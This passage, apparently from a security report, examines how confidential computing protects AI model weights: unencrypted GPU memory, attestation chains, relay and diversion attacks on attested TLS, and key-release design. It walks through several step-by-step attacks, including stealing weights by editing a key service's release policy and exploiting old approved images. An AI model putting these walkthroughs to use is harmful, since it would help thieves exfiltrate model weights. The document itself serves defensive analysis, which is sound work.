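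NVIDIA's technical documents are a better guide. The August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external video memory, but the B200 entry has no such statement. The white paper mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but only in a passage on availability, and it never describes encryption of HBM. The 2026 post highlights NVLink encryption but does not mention HBM encryption, which NVIDIA would have good reason to advertise if it existed. The developer should therefore assume that HBM on the B200 and B300 holds plaintext, although NVIDIA has not said so outright.

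The RTX PRO 6000 probably differs because its memory chips sit outside the processor's package, where probes can reach the wiring more easily. NVIDIA's notes do not name the cipher mode or mention replay protection, so it is unclear whether this encryption shares the weaknesses of deterministic encryption.

Less is known about Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Jain and colleagues describe its rack-scale system as the largest domain that NVIDIA's confidential mode protects, but they do not discuss how it protects HBM. The domain ends at the rack, so traffic to other racks needs its own encryption.

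### Why plaintext in the package is hard to reach

HBM sits inside the GPU package, so an attacker cannot unplug it like a memory module or slide an interposer into a slot. The wiring inside the package is dense and lies under protective layers. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package to probe it technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. The GPU's HBM lacks the encryption that protects the processor's DRAM, but it is much harder to reach.

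This argument assumes that the risk of destroying a chip would deter an attacker. A failed attempt would lose the copy of the weights on that GPU, but the same weights are on every server that runs the model. An attacker could also practise on GPUs bought for the purpose, and would need to succeed only once. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report that anyone has read HBM by opening a package, or describe an attempt that tests how difficult it is. The claim that it is difficult is therefore an engineering judgement.

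The argument also depends on the access controls working. A hypervisor that gets past an AMD processor's access controls still gets ciphertext, but a flaw in the GPU's firewall or firmware could expose the weights in plaintext. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about firmware attacks.

They also argue, without giving a measurement, that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much, because a GPU reads its weights each time it runs the model. Memory encryption is workable on other hardware, since it slows AMD's server processors only slightly and the RTX PRO 6000 uses it, but HBM has to deliver data much faster than a server's DRAM.

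### CloakLM's scrambled memory

Jain and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose making stolen memory harder to interpret. Inference software usually stores a model's layers in order and in large continuous blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM is a software layer for PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used AI programs, that breaks up this order in three ways:

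1. It loads the layers in random order.
2. It scatters their 2 MB pages across GPU memory and can move them again while the model runs.
3. It fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

The researchers tested CloakLM with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on L40S cards. Normally, about 91% of the address ranges of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were contiguous in physical memory, and CloakLM cut this to 2.4%. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of model from a memory dump in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild models larger than 64 MB in the same time with it. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

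CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of individual inference steps. It mainly slows start-up, when the extra traffic adds about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. If this rate held for the developer's 140 GB, loading would take about two and a half minutes longer. Scattering the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and repeating it every 1,500 steps left overall performance stable.

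These results do not show that CloakLM would protect HBM in confidential mode. The L40S has ordinary graphics memory on the card rather than HBM, and the researchers obtained their dumps through a modified driver. They also simulated the PCIe eavesdropping in software and tested it on a small image classifier. The attack they defeated tries different orders of memory segments until the model gives a known answer. A better attack might look for statistical patterns in the weights, because each 2 MB page still holds about a million plaintext parameters at two bytes each.

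Unlike confidential computing, CloakLM's threat model also treats the host's operating system and hypervisor as trusted. Anyone who learns the page layout can undo the scrambling. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make attacks harder, and they present CloakLM as a complement to confidential computing.

### Clearing the memory for the next customer

When a CVM shuts down, the processor can discard its key, leaving only useless ciphertext in the server's DRAM. HBM needs to be overwritten instead. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the session keys are destroyed when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets, but destroying them has no effect on weights that the GPU has already decrypted.

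NVIDIA has two ways of clearing GPU memory. While the CVM is running, the driver divides freed memory into chunks and signs a command to overwrite each one. SEC2 checks the signature, writes zeros and signals that it has finished. At the end of the session, SEC2 can reset the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of NVIDIA's patents, the reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again.

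Gu and colleagues checked part of the first process by intercepting the signing of the commands and tracing where the requests came from. A malicious host could tamper with the unprotected completion signals, but the researchers did not show that this leaves old data behind. They also report no test in which they read the memory back, for example by filling the GPU with a known pattern, resetting it, assigning it to another CVM and searching for what remained. Without such a test, the developer has to trust NVIDIA about this part of the post-session window. Incomplete clearing is a realistic concern, since Jain and colleagues cite earlier attacks that exploited it in public clouds.

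### What confidential mode costs

Jain and colleagues put the added latency of confidential computing at about 10–20%, citing studies from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 measurements range from almost nothing to more than a third:

| Test | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Inference with unmodified software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Inference with modified software | Usually under 1% |
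| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s | Inference, long answers | About 1.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Inference, long answers | About 3% lower throughput |
| NVIDIA, B300 server | Inference | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training, mostly at 16-bit precision | About 10–13% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training, 8-bit precision | 24% more time |

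The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in all of these tests. The delay comes from communication, and one source of it is the encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the CPU to start work on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with confidential mode on and 3.45 with it off. The added time per step is therefore roughly:

added time = number of instructions × 12 microseconds

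In one test with the vLLM inference software, the CPU sent about 185 instructions for each step of generation. The formula predicts a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, as the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79. A CUDA graph, which records many operations and starts them all with one instruction, removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

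The 34–39% loss has another cause. Inference software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the unmodified software had to wait for the copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. The modified version moves the copying to a separate worker so the GPU can continue.

NVLink encryption slows communication between Blackwell GPUs, and software cannot remove the slowdown. It slowed direct transfers between B200s by about 11–18%. The effect on a service depends on how much the GPUs communicate, which they do most while processing the prompt. In one eight-GPU test with prompts of 1,024 tokens, performance fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and by 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A law firm that asks for one-line summaries of long contracts could therefore see a larger slowdown than one that asks for full drafts.

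Training has a higher overhead because GPUs must exchange large amounts of data at every step. Lower precision makes the arithmetic faster without reducing this traffic, so encryption takes up a larger share of the time. These results are not directly comparable with those from Hopper servers, because Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic.

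## What does an attestation prove, and who vouches for it?

The developer's key service uses an attestation report to decide whether to release the decryption key for the weights. A valid report shows that someone with a certified key signed a particular set of measurements and version numbers. The developer needs further checks, and has to trust several companies, to conclude that the server is safe or even that it is the machine at the other end of the connection.

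### One attestation, from nonce to verdict

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how attestation works in Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties compute together inside CVMs. The developer's key service could follow much the same steps:

1. The key service sends the CVM a nonce, a random number that it will never use again. Cocos AI's nonces are 64 bytes long.
2. The CVM creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
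3. The CVM hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks the hardware for a report. The hardware copies this hash into a field called report data without interpreting it.
4. The hardware adds the measurement of the code loaded at launch, the firmware versions and the CVM's security settings, and then signs the whole report.
5. The key service checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates up to the attestation root, of which it already has a copy.
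6. It recomputes the hash from the nonce and the public key. A match shows that the report is new and that it belongs to this key.
7. It compares the remaining fields with its reference values, the measurements and minimum versions that the developer has approved in advance.
8. If everything passes, it encrypts the key for the weights with the CVM's public key and sends it.

The developer can calculate the reference measurement of its own CVM image before uploading it, but it depends on the chip makers for firmware values. Measurements have to match exactly, so every update to the inference program needs a new reference value. A sound server running the update cannot get the key until the developer adds that value, and an old version with a known security hole can still get the key until the developer removes its value.

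Skipping a single comparison can make the other checks useless. In August 2026 Cocos AI published an advisory that its software could accept AMD reports with empty or missing report data. Such a report is not tied to the nonce or the public key, so an attacker could present somebody else's report. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) collects several advisories, including this one. Muhammad Usama Sardar, of TU Dresden, leads much of the research on attestation protocols.

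### The key in each chip

On AMD's processors, the Secure Processor signs reports with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Its firmware derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware's version numbers. AMD certifies the VCEK with an intermediate key, the ASK, and certifies the ASK with its root key, the ARK. A verifier can download the certificates from AMD's Key Distribution Service. Some cloud companies use a different key, the VLEK, which AMD issues to the company rather than to one chip.

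Intel's chain has an extra link. A program called the quoting enclave runs on the server's main processor, isolated by SGX, and signs the report with its own attestation key. A second Intel enclave signs that key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which derives from secrets in the chip. Intel certifies the PCK, and that certificate leads to Intel's root. Because both enclaves run on the main processor, their keys can pass through the server's DRAM, and Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract an Intel signing key there.

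NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each data-centre GPU during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. The signature on each of the GPU's attestation reports can be traced to this key and from there to NVIDIA's root certificate. A customer can check a report with NVIDIA's software or send it to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a signed verdict. Either way, NVIDIA supplies the reference values for the GPU's closed firmware.

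### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation lets customers verify the initial state of their workload and authenticate the hardware, according to *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in CVMs. If an attacker breaks into the inference server an hour after launch, the launch measurement stays the same. Some systems also record measurements while they run, but these cover only the events the software was written to record. A matching hash also doesn't show that the code is safe.

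A report also cannot show where the server is. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, a set of slides for an Internet standards meeting, that the cloud company is the only source for a machine's location and also assigns the virtual machine's identifier. The report formats have fields for the platform and its owner, but these are typically empty. Even if they were filled in, a malicious operator could supply the identifier of a machine it had already compromised.

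An attacker can also run a program that passes attestation. Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems, uses a coordinator to manage a group of CVMs. GitLab's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) describes how an attacker could start a coordinator that passed validation but used a secret seed the attacker had chosen. If the attacker redirected traffic to this coordinator, some customers would have accepted it as their own.

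Finally, a signature does not show that only one machine has the signing key. Someone else could also have the private key that the CVM creates in step 2. The hardware signs whatever hash it receives, so a report can authenticate a public key even if the matching private key is easy to guess. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make some random-number instructions return poor random values while still signaling success. They do not claim that anyone has broken an attested connection this way.

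### Tying the GPU to the CPU

In the running example, the developer needs a report from the CVM and one from each of the eight GPUs. Nine valid reports do not by themselves prove that those GPUs are the ones attached to the CVM. A malicious operator could combine the CVM's report with reports from genuine, correctly configured GPUs in another server, while connecting the CVM to GPUs with confidential mode switched off. The developer would see only valid signatures, but the weights would go to GPUs whose memory the host can read. Even one such GPU among the eight would expose 17.5 GB of the weights.

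Using the same nonce for every report shows that the reports are recent, but it does not solve this problem, because the operator can forward the nonce to any number of machines.

A better method is to have the software inside the CVM check the GPUs. It opens an encrypted session with each card, obtains the card's report, verifies it and sends data only if the report is acceptable. The session keys tie the report to the card that will receive the weights. The checking program is part of the CVM's measurement, so the key service can confirm from the CPU's report that the checks will run. If the key service examines the GPU reports itself, the CVM can include a hash of them in its own report data.

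An older flaw that didn't involve GPUs shows how such a link can fail. Constellation, another Edgeless Systems product, used a TPM, a security chip that stores measurements of a machine's software. According to GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023), Constellation tied a new machine's public key to its TPM but not to the measurements stored there. A sufficiently privileged cloud employee could therefore have added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster. Edgeless Systems fixed the flaw in version 2.5.2.

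### From a hash to readable code

The law firm cannot tell what a program does from its hash. But if the developer publishes the source code and makes the build reproducible, anyone can compile the code with the same tools and get a byte-for-byte identical file. They can then calculate its measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Ordinary builds often produce different files from the same code because the compiler inserts a date or processes files in a different order.

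Reproducible builds do not prevent the developer from preparing a special version for one customer, but public logs address this. Help Net Security's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) reports that Meta's Private Processing system records every CVM image it uses in production in an append-only ledger with outside witnesses. The glasses are meant to check a server's report against the ledger and refuse to connect if the image is missing. Apple does the same for Private Cloud Compute, its own AI service, according to the essay on Unmitigated Risk. Meta or Apple could still write a malicious image, but it would have to appear in the log, where outsiders could find it.

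They would then have to work out what it does. Digital Trends' *Meta knows its smart glasses have a privacy problem* reports that Meta will give researchers binaries and documentation. This allows an independent audit, but a hidden logging function is much harder to find in a binary than in source code. Meta has announced no date for bringing the system to its glasses.

Customers also need a way to check any software that the cloud company supplies inside the CVM. In May 2025, Sardar and colleagues compared three providers and found that Amazon's virtual-machine firmware was open source and independently reproducible, while Microsoft's and Google's was not. Where the firmware is closed, customers have to trust the provider for the first code that runs inside the CVM. Sardar and colleagues also found that Microsoft's customers could not fetch the raw attestation report directly.

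### Diverting a connection to another server

The law firm's software normally connects to the AI service over TLS. A certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to the service's hostname, and the server proves that it has the key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange or replaces the certificate with one. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid name and a valid report are not enough if they authenticate different endpoints.

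Sardar and his co-authors examined these protocols with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The diversion attack that they found in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft Internet standard would work against the law firm as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the attestation key of one server anywhere in the world. The manufacturer has not revoked its certificate.
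2. The law firm's software tries to connect to the AI service. The attacker controls part of the network and sends the connection to a machine of its own.
3. This machine creates a TLS key pair. The attacker uses the stolen attestation key to sign a report that contains the new public key and the measurements of the approved software.
4. The law firm's software checks the signature, the certificate chain and the measurements, and accepts them all.
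5. It encrypts the contract for the attacker's machine and sends it.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that the attack works because both protocols send the report in place of the usual certificate. The report does not contain the service's hostname, so the client cannot tell one certified machine from another. One compromised machine could endanger every connection that uses such a protocol. The remedy is to require both an ordinary certificate and a report, so that the attacker must also steal the certificate's private key.

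*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes tying each machine to the organisation that owns it. It argues that diverting a connection is dangerous only if the attacker can send it to a machine where a physical attack is feasible. This argument depends on the paper's assumption that keys leak only through physical attacks. The proposal also gives little protection against the legitimate owner, who has physical access and whose affiliation is genuine.

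### Seven ways to bind a report, and CVE-2026-33697

The relay attack works with a genuine report. The attacker sits between the law firm and a genuine CVM, forwards the law firm's nonce to the CVM and passes the resulting report back. If the report contains only the nonce, the law firm accepts it while sharing its encryption keys with the attacker.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven values that a server could put in the report data during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They found all seven vulnerable:

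| Value in the report data | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing |
| A separate attestation nonce | |
| An early exporter, which both sides derive from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
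| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier version of the draft Internet standard |

None of these values contains a secret that only the client and the server share. TLS also creates the keys for application data at the end of the handshake, after the server has sent its report, so the report cannot include anything derived from them.

Adding the server's public key still makes the attack harder. The server has to sign part of the handshake with the matching private key, so the attacker must first get that key out of the CVM. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes this version of the attack in Cocos AI and lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

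CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Published scores for several hardware attacks on confidential computing range from 2.5 to 5.9, so Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the technology. The scores are poor evidence for that. An attacker exploiting the CVE must already have a key stolen from the CVM, and may need one of the lower-scoring hardware attacks to steal it. Chuang and colleagues' attack extracted keys but has no score. Sardar and colleagues are still right that the attestation report adds no further protection once the TLS key leaks.

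Their count of 14 published entries also overstates the number of separate flaws, since three of the entries (the CVE, its European listing and Cocos AI's original advisory) have the same title. The most severe of the 14, for Contrast, concerns the substitution of software images.

### The vendors' replies and the standards work

Miladinovic and colleagues, writing for Cocos AI, accept the analysis. They say their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but a good design should not depend on this alone. They plan to tie the report to the handshake keys and to explore attestation after the handshake. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* reports that there was no patch when the CVE appeared in March 2026, and recommends updating firmware and tightening attestation policies to reduce the risk.

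In July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks, and the Consortium's prototype was archived. In September, Privasys, which makes similar software, replaced its handshake attestation, and Sardar and colleagues wrote that both Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. Their timeline includes no acknowledgement from Meta. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attack.

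Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, recommends attesting a CVM first and then giving it a secret to authenticate its connections with. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, claims that this makes diversion impossible because an impostor could not obtain the secret. That is true unless the impostor has stolen a valid attestation key, which it could use to forge the report and receive the secret. Sardar's 2025 slides had already illustrated this problem for services that release keys.

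Sardar now favours attestation after the handshake. The client first completes an ordinary TLS connection and checks the server's certificate. It then requests a report tied to that connection's keys and holds back its prompt until the report passes. A relayed report would fail because the genuine CVM would have attested to a different connection. The client can also ask for a new report later, which a handshake does not allow. This approach adds an exchange of messages. In an earlier talk, Sardar had preferred attestation during the handshake because it avoided this delay.

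The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group called SEAT for this problem. One draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July 2026, but two similar drafts remained. Sardar is not neutral in the dispute, because he co-authored a competing draft for attestation after the handshake. He writes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that his analysis of that draft is still under way.

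### Why vulnerable machines can stay trusted

When a manufacturer finds a flaw in its firmware, it issues an update with a higher version number. Because AMD's VCEK depends on the version, an updated chip signs with a new key that old firmware cannot produce. Intel's certificates also record the version. The update protects the developer only if the developer's key service raises its minimum version to match. Many operators need weeks to update their servers, so a service that raises the minimum immediately will lose access to machines it needs.

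A flaw can also stay secret while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD in August 2025 about a software attack that could forge AMD's attestation reports, and they published the attack in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. For about eight months, customers had no public reason to reject an affected server.

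Updates do not protect against some hardware attacks. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a September 2026 attack that can forge TDX attestation with a circuit costing less than $200. No simple software patch can fix it, and Intel and AMD both consider it outside their threat models because it requires physical access. A TDX server can therefore have the latest firmware, a valid certificate and an approved status and still be vulnerable to this attack.

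If a key is stolen, the manufacturer can add the machine's certificate to a revocation list. But someone has to discover the theft first, and copying a key may leave no trace. The key service also has to download and check the list, which is a configurable setting in Cocos AI. Manufacturers have a strong reason not to revoke every chip that is open to a physical attack, because doing so would cut off every honest customer using that generation. The developer could accept only chips whose identifiers it has listed, but participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a customer would get a trustworthy list.

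### Trusting the manufacturer

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each control an attestation root. Any of them could certify a key stored on an ordinary computer, and whoever held that key could sign reports for a TEE that does not exist. A manufacturer could also sign altered firmware, or have its verification service approve a machine that should fail. A public log of software images would not reveal a false certificate, because the forged report would contain the measurement of an approved image.

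A manufacturer might do this because the law compels it to. All three companies are based in the United States, and a government with authority over them could order them to cooperate and keep the order secret. None of them is publicly known to have issued a false certificate, but the attestation protocol would not reveal one. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, told *The Register* that confidential computing alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty (statement reproduced in Sardar and colleagues).

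Using chips from two manufacturers reduces this risk less than it might seem to. Suppose the developer requires a CPU report from Intel and GPU reports from NVIDIA. An attacker with a false Intel certificate could attach genuine NVIDIA GPUs to an unprotected machine. The GPU reports would pass, and the attacker could read the weights and prompts in the machine's ordinary memory before they reached the GPUs.

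The developer can rely less on a manufacturer's verification service by checking reports on its own computers. This prevents the service from returning a false verdict and the manufacturer from learning when each server starts. The developer would still need the manufacturer's certificates, firmware reference values and revocation lists.

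## Who can decrypt the weights, and where do they lie unencrypted?

Even if a developer checks every attestation report correctly, anyone who can change its key service's rules for releasing the key can decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. The weights also exist in plaintext on the machines that trained them, and copies may survive in backups long after the rented server has shut down.

### From the training run to the backups

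The developer's 140 GB of weights pass through nine stages, and the people who could copy them change along the way:

| Stage | Form of the weights | Who could copy them | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plaintext in GPUs and saved files | Engineers, cluster administrators, intruders | Pre-session |
| Storage of the finished model | Plaintext to anyone with read access | Researchers, storage administrators, intruders | Pre-session |
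| Encryption for deployment | Plaintext in, ciphertext out | Whoever controls the machine that encrypts | Pre-session |
| Cloud storage | Ciphertext | The operator, who cannot read the copy without the key | Pre-session |
| Key release | Ciphertext, with its key on the way to the CVM | Whoever controls the key service or its policy | Decryption |
| Loading | Plaintext in the CVM and the GPUs, ciphertext between them | The approved program, or an attacker who breaks the TEE | Decryption |
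| Serving | Plaintext in the GPUs' HBM | The same, plus users who reconstruct part of the model from its answers | Decryption |
| Shutdown | Plaintext until the GPUs clear their memory | Anyone who can reach memory that still holds data | Decryption and post-session |
| Backups | Plaintext, or ciphertext whose key still exists | Backup administrators and holders of old keys | Post-session |

The pre-session window can last for months, and it involves the most people. A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which it can resume after a crash. A developer that keeps 20 checkpoints has 20 more plaintext files of at least 140 GB each. Disk encryption adds little protection, because the storage system decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it.

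*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had given copies to outsiders before the leaks. To use a model, a thief who has its weights needs only the computing power to run it and its architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might infer from the weights.

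For its second security level and above, RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to shorten the time that the weights are unencrypted. The developer can harden its training servers, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the originals, though its researchers would then have no plaintext copy to study or fine-tune. Or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that even its own staff never have direct access. This is difficult for a frontier model on present hardware, because NVIDIA's confidential mode slows training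 and doesn't extend beyond a single rack, while frontier training runs use many.

### How the key reaches the CVM

Developers usually encrypt large files with two keys, a method called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key-encryption key, which stays in the key service, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. With W for the weights, K for the data key and M for the key-encryption key, the developer stores two things:

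Encrypt(K, W) and Encrypt(M, K)

Combining the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend with NVIDIA's way of loading a GPU, the weights reach the server as follows:

1. The developer creates a random data key of 32 bytes and encrypts the 140 GB with it. The key service wraps the data key, and the developer uploads the wrapped key and the encrypted weights to the cloud company's storage.
2. The host starts the CVM and passes both items to it. The host can copy them but cannot open either.
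3. The CVM creates an ephemeral key pair, which it will use only once.
4. The CVM requests an attestation report that contains the ephemeral public key or its hash. It sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key service through the host's network.
5. The key service verifies the report and then consults its release policy, the developer's list of programs, settings and firmware versions that may receive this key.
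6. If the report satisfies the policy, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the ephemeral public key and sends it back. The host carries this message too, but only the CVM has the matching private key.
7. The CVM recovers the data key and decrypts the weights piece by piece in its own memory.
8. The GPU driver in the CVM encrypts each piece again with a session key and sends it through the bounce buffer to the GPU, which decrypts it into HBM.

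The weights are therefore encrypted with three different keys on their way to the GPU: the data key in storage, the processor's memory key in DRAM, and the session key on the PCIe link. The key service controls only the data key. Once it releases that key, the safety of the weights depends on the CVM and the GPUs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the key goes straight to the accelerator and the CPU only forwards ciphertext it cannot decrypt. This would remove step 7 and the CVM's access to the plaintext. NVIDIA's current setup cannot do this because the driver in the CVM needs the plaintext to encrypt it for the GPU.

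AES-GCM, a common choice for encrypting weights, can encrypt at most about 68.7 GB with one key and one nonce, so the developer has to divide the 140 GB file into at least three parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a developer could exceed a cipher's safe limits by encrypting many models, or the same model many times, with one key. Using a new data key for each encryption avoids this.

### Three places to put the key service

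The cryptography is the same wherever the key service runs, but its location determines who can get around it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three:

| Location | Who could release the key to an unapproved machine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider, and any administrator who can edit the policy | Little to build, but the developer has to trust the provider |
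| A server run by the developer | The developer's own administrators, and anyone who breaks into the server | Storing keys safely and verifying reports correctly |
| A TEE | Anyone who can break the TEE or get a malicious version approved | Keeping the key when the TEE restarts |

The cloud provider's own key management service is the most convenient option, because it may already support policies that release keys only to attested TEEs. But the provider then both runs the server and holds the key, so it could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. The TEE would still protect the developer from other customers and from an intruder who has compromised the host but not the key service.

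A developer that runs the service itself removes the cloud company from this decision but takes on a demanding engineering job. The connection to the CVM now crosses the internet, and a bug in the code that verifies reports could release the key to an ordinary computer. An attacker can no longer edit the policy through the cloud account, but the developer's server still has a policy and administrators who can change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstate the benefit when they write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy.

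Inside a TEE, the key service can generate the key in protected memory and never reveal it to an administrator. RAND's conditions for its two highest levels effectively require this. However, some kinds of CVM have no safe place to store a secret between restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a TEE that always stays on and keeps the key in encrypted memory, but a power failure could then destroy the only copy. The developer could run several such TEEs and let each give the key to a replacement that passes attestation. Someone must approve the replacement's code, and whoever can do that can also approve a version that exports the key.

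NVIDIA's reference design for running a developer's model on a customer's premises only partly settles who can decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the developer build and sign the CVM image, encrypt the model, and upload the keys and the release policy to a key management system "on-prem". The customer's operator configures the hardware and launches the CVM. NVIDIA states that the model provider controls the keys, but the flow does not specify who administers the machine that stores them. If the bank in the earlier example runs that machine with its own staff, they may be able to read the keys directly, and the developer would again be relying on a contract. A developer adopting this design would need the key system to be a sealed device or a TEE of its own.

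The developer can also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights, which gives an attacker fewer chances to request the key. This suits a deployment that starts new servers once a month, but it is less practical for one that has to restart crashed servers automatically at any hour.

### Stealing the weights with a policy edit

Suppose the developer uses the cloud provider's key service, and an attacker steals the password of one of the developer's cloud administrators. The theft, adapted from an example that Pattern Labs and Anthropic give for Amazon's cloud, goes as follows:

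1. The attacker logs in as the administrator and finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, with the wrapped data key beside them.
2. The attacker looks up the key-encryption key in the key service. Its policy permits decryption only for a TEE with an approved measurement.
3. The attacker adds a line that also permits the administrator's account.
4. The attacker asks the service to unwrap the data key. The request satisfies the new policy, so the service complies.
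5. The attacker downloads the weights and decrypts them on an ordinary computer.

The download would take just under two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The theft did not involve a TEE, so attestation, memory encryption and the GPU's firewall could not prevent it.

Permission to edit the policy is as valuable as permission to decrypt, although an access review may treat it as routine administration. The developer can require a second person to approve every edit, and RAND expects approval by several people for sensitive access at its third level. The key service should also log each edit and each request. An alarm triggered by the edit might stop an attacker who still has to find the weights, but probably not one who has already copied the encrypted weights and needs only the 32-byte key.

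### Old images, debug mode and poisoned builds

An attacker can also exploit an image that the policy approves, without changing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call one form of this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Suppose version 7 of the developer's inference program has a bug that lets a malformed request run code inside the CVM. The developer moves its servers to version 8 but forgets to remove version 7's measurement from the policy. An attacker who controls the host starts version 7, which is not secret, and uses its genuine attestation report to obtain the key. The attacker then exploits the bug to read the weights.

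The developer has to withdraw a version's measurement as soon as it learns of a serious flaw in that version, even if some of its own servers still run it. Those servers will keep working until they restart, and then they will fail to get the key. Delaying the withdrawal to avoid an outage gives an attacker that much longer to act.

A simpler mistake is to ignore debug mode. Both SEV-SNP and TDX let a customer start a CVM in this mode, which allows the host to inspect its memory for debugging during development. The attestation report records the setting, but a key service that checks the program's measurement and ignores the debug setting will release the key to an approved program whose memory the operator can read.

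A compromised build system is harder to detect, because the developer itself approves the result. The attacker alters the compiler or one of the libraries on the build machine, so the finished image contains a function that leaks the weights. The developer then measures the image, adds the measurement to the policy and signs it, so every later check succeeds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that some build tools for Intel's SGX came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

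A reproducible build would reveal tampering on one build machine, because a second team's file would differ. But if both teams download a library that contains malicious code, their files would match and the comparison would not reveal it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the components that the program needs. An inference server needs many components, including GPU drivers and a library such as PyTorch.

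### What revocation cannot undo

The operator can copy the encrypted weights at any time and keep them until someone steals the key, finds a flaw in the cipher, or builds a large quantum computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this "harvest now, decrypt later" attack in their threat model. A large quantum computer would probably threaten the exchange in steps 4 to 6 before the encrypted weights themselves, because the public-key methods now in common use are much more vulnerable to it than AES with a 256-bit key. A thief who had recorded that exchange could recover the data key from it and decrypt the weights.

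Changing the key-encryption key helps only if the developer destroys every copy of the old one. If the developer rewraps the data key with a new key but keeps the old key in a backup, a thief who has the old wrapped data key can unwrap it with that backup. Destroying every copy makes the stolen wrapped key useless, but a thief who has already obtained the data key can still read the weights. If a thief has to wait to get the old key, the theft may also become less worthwhile. A five-year-old model has probably lost most of its commercial value, but it may still be dangerous if it can help someone make a weapon.

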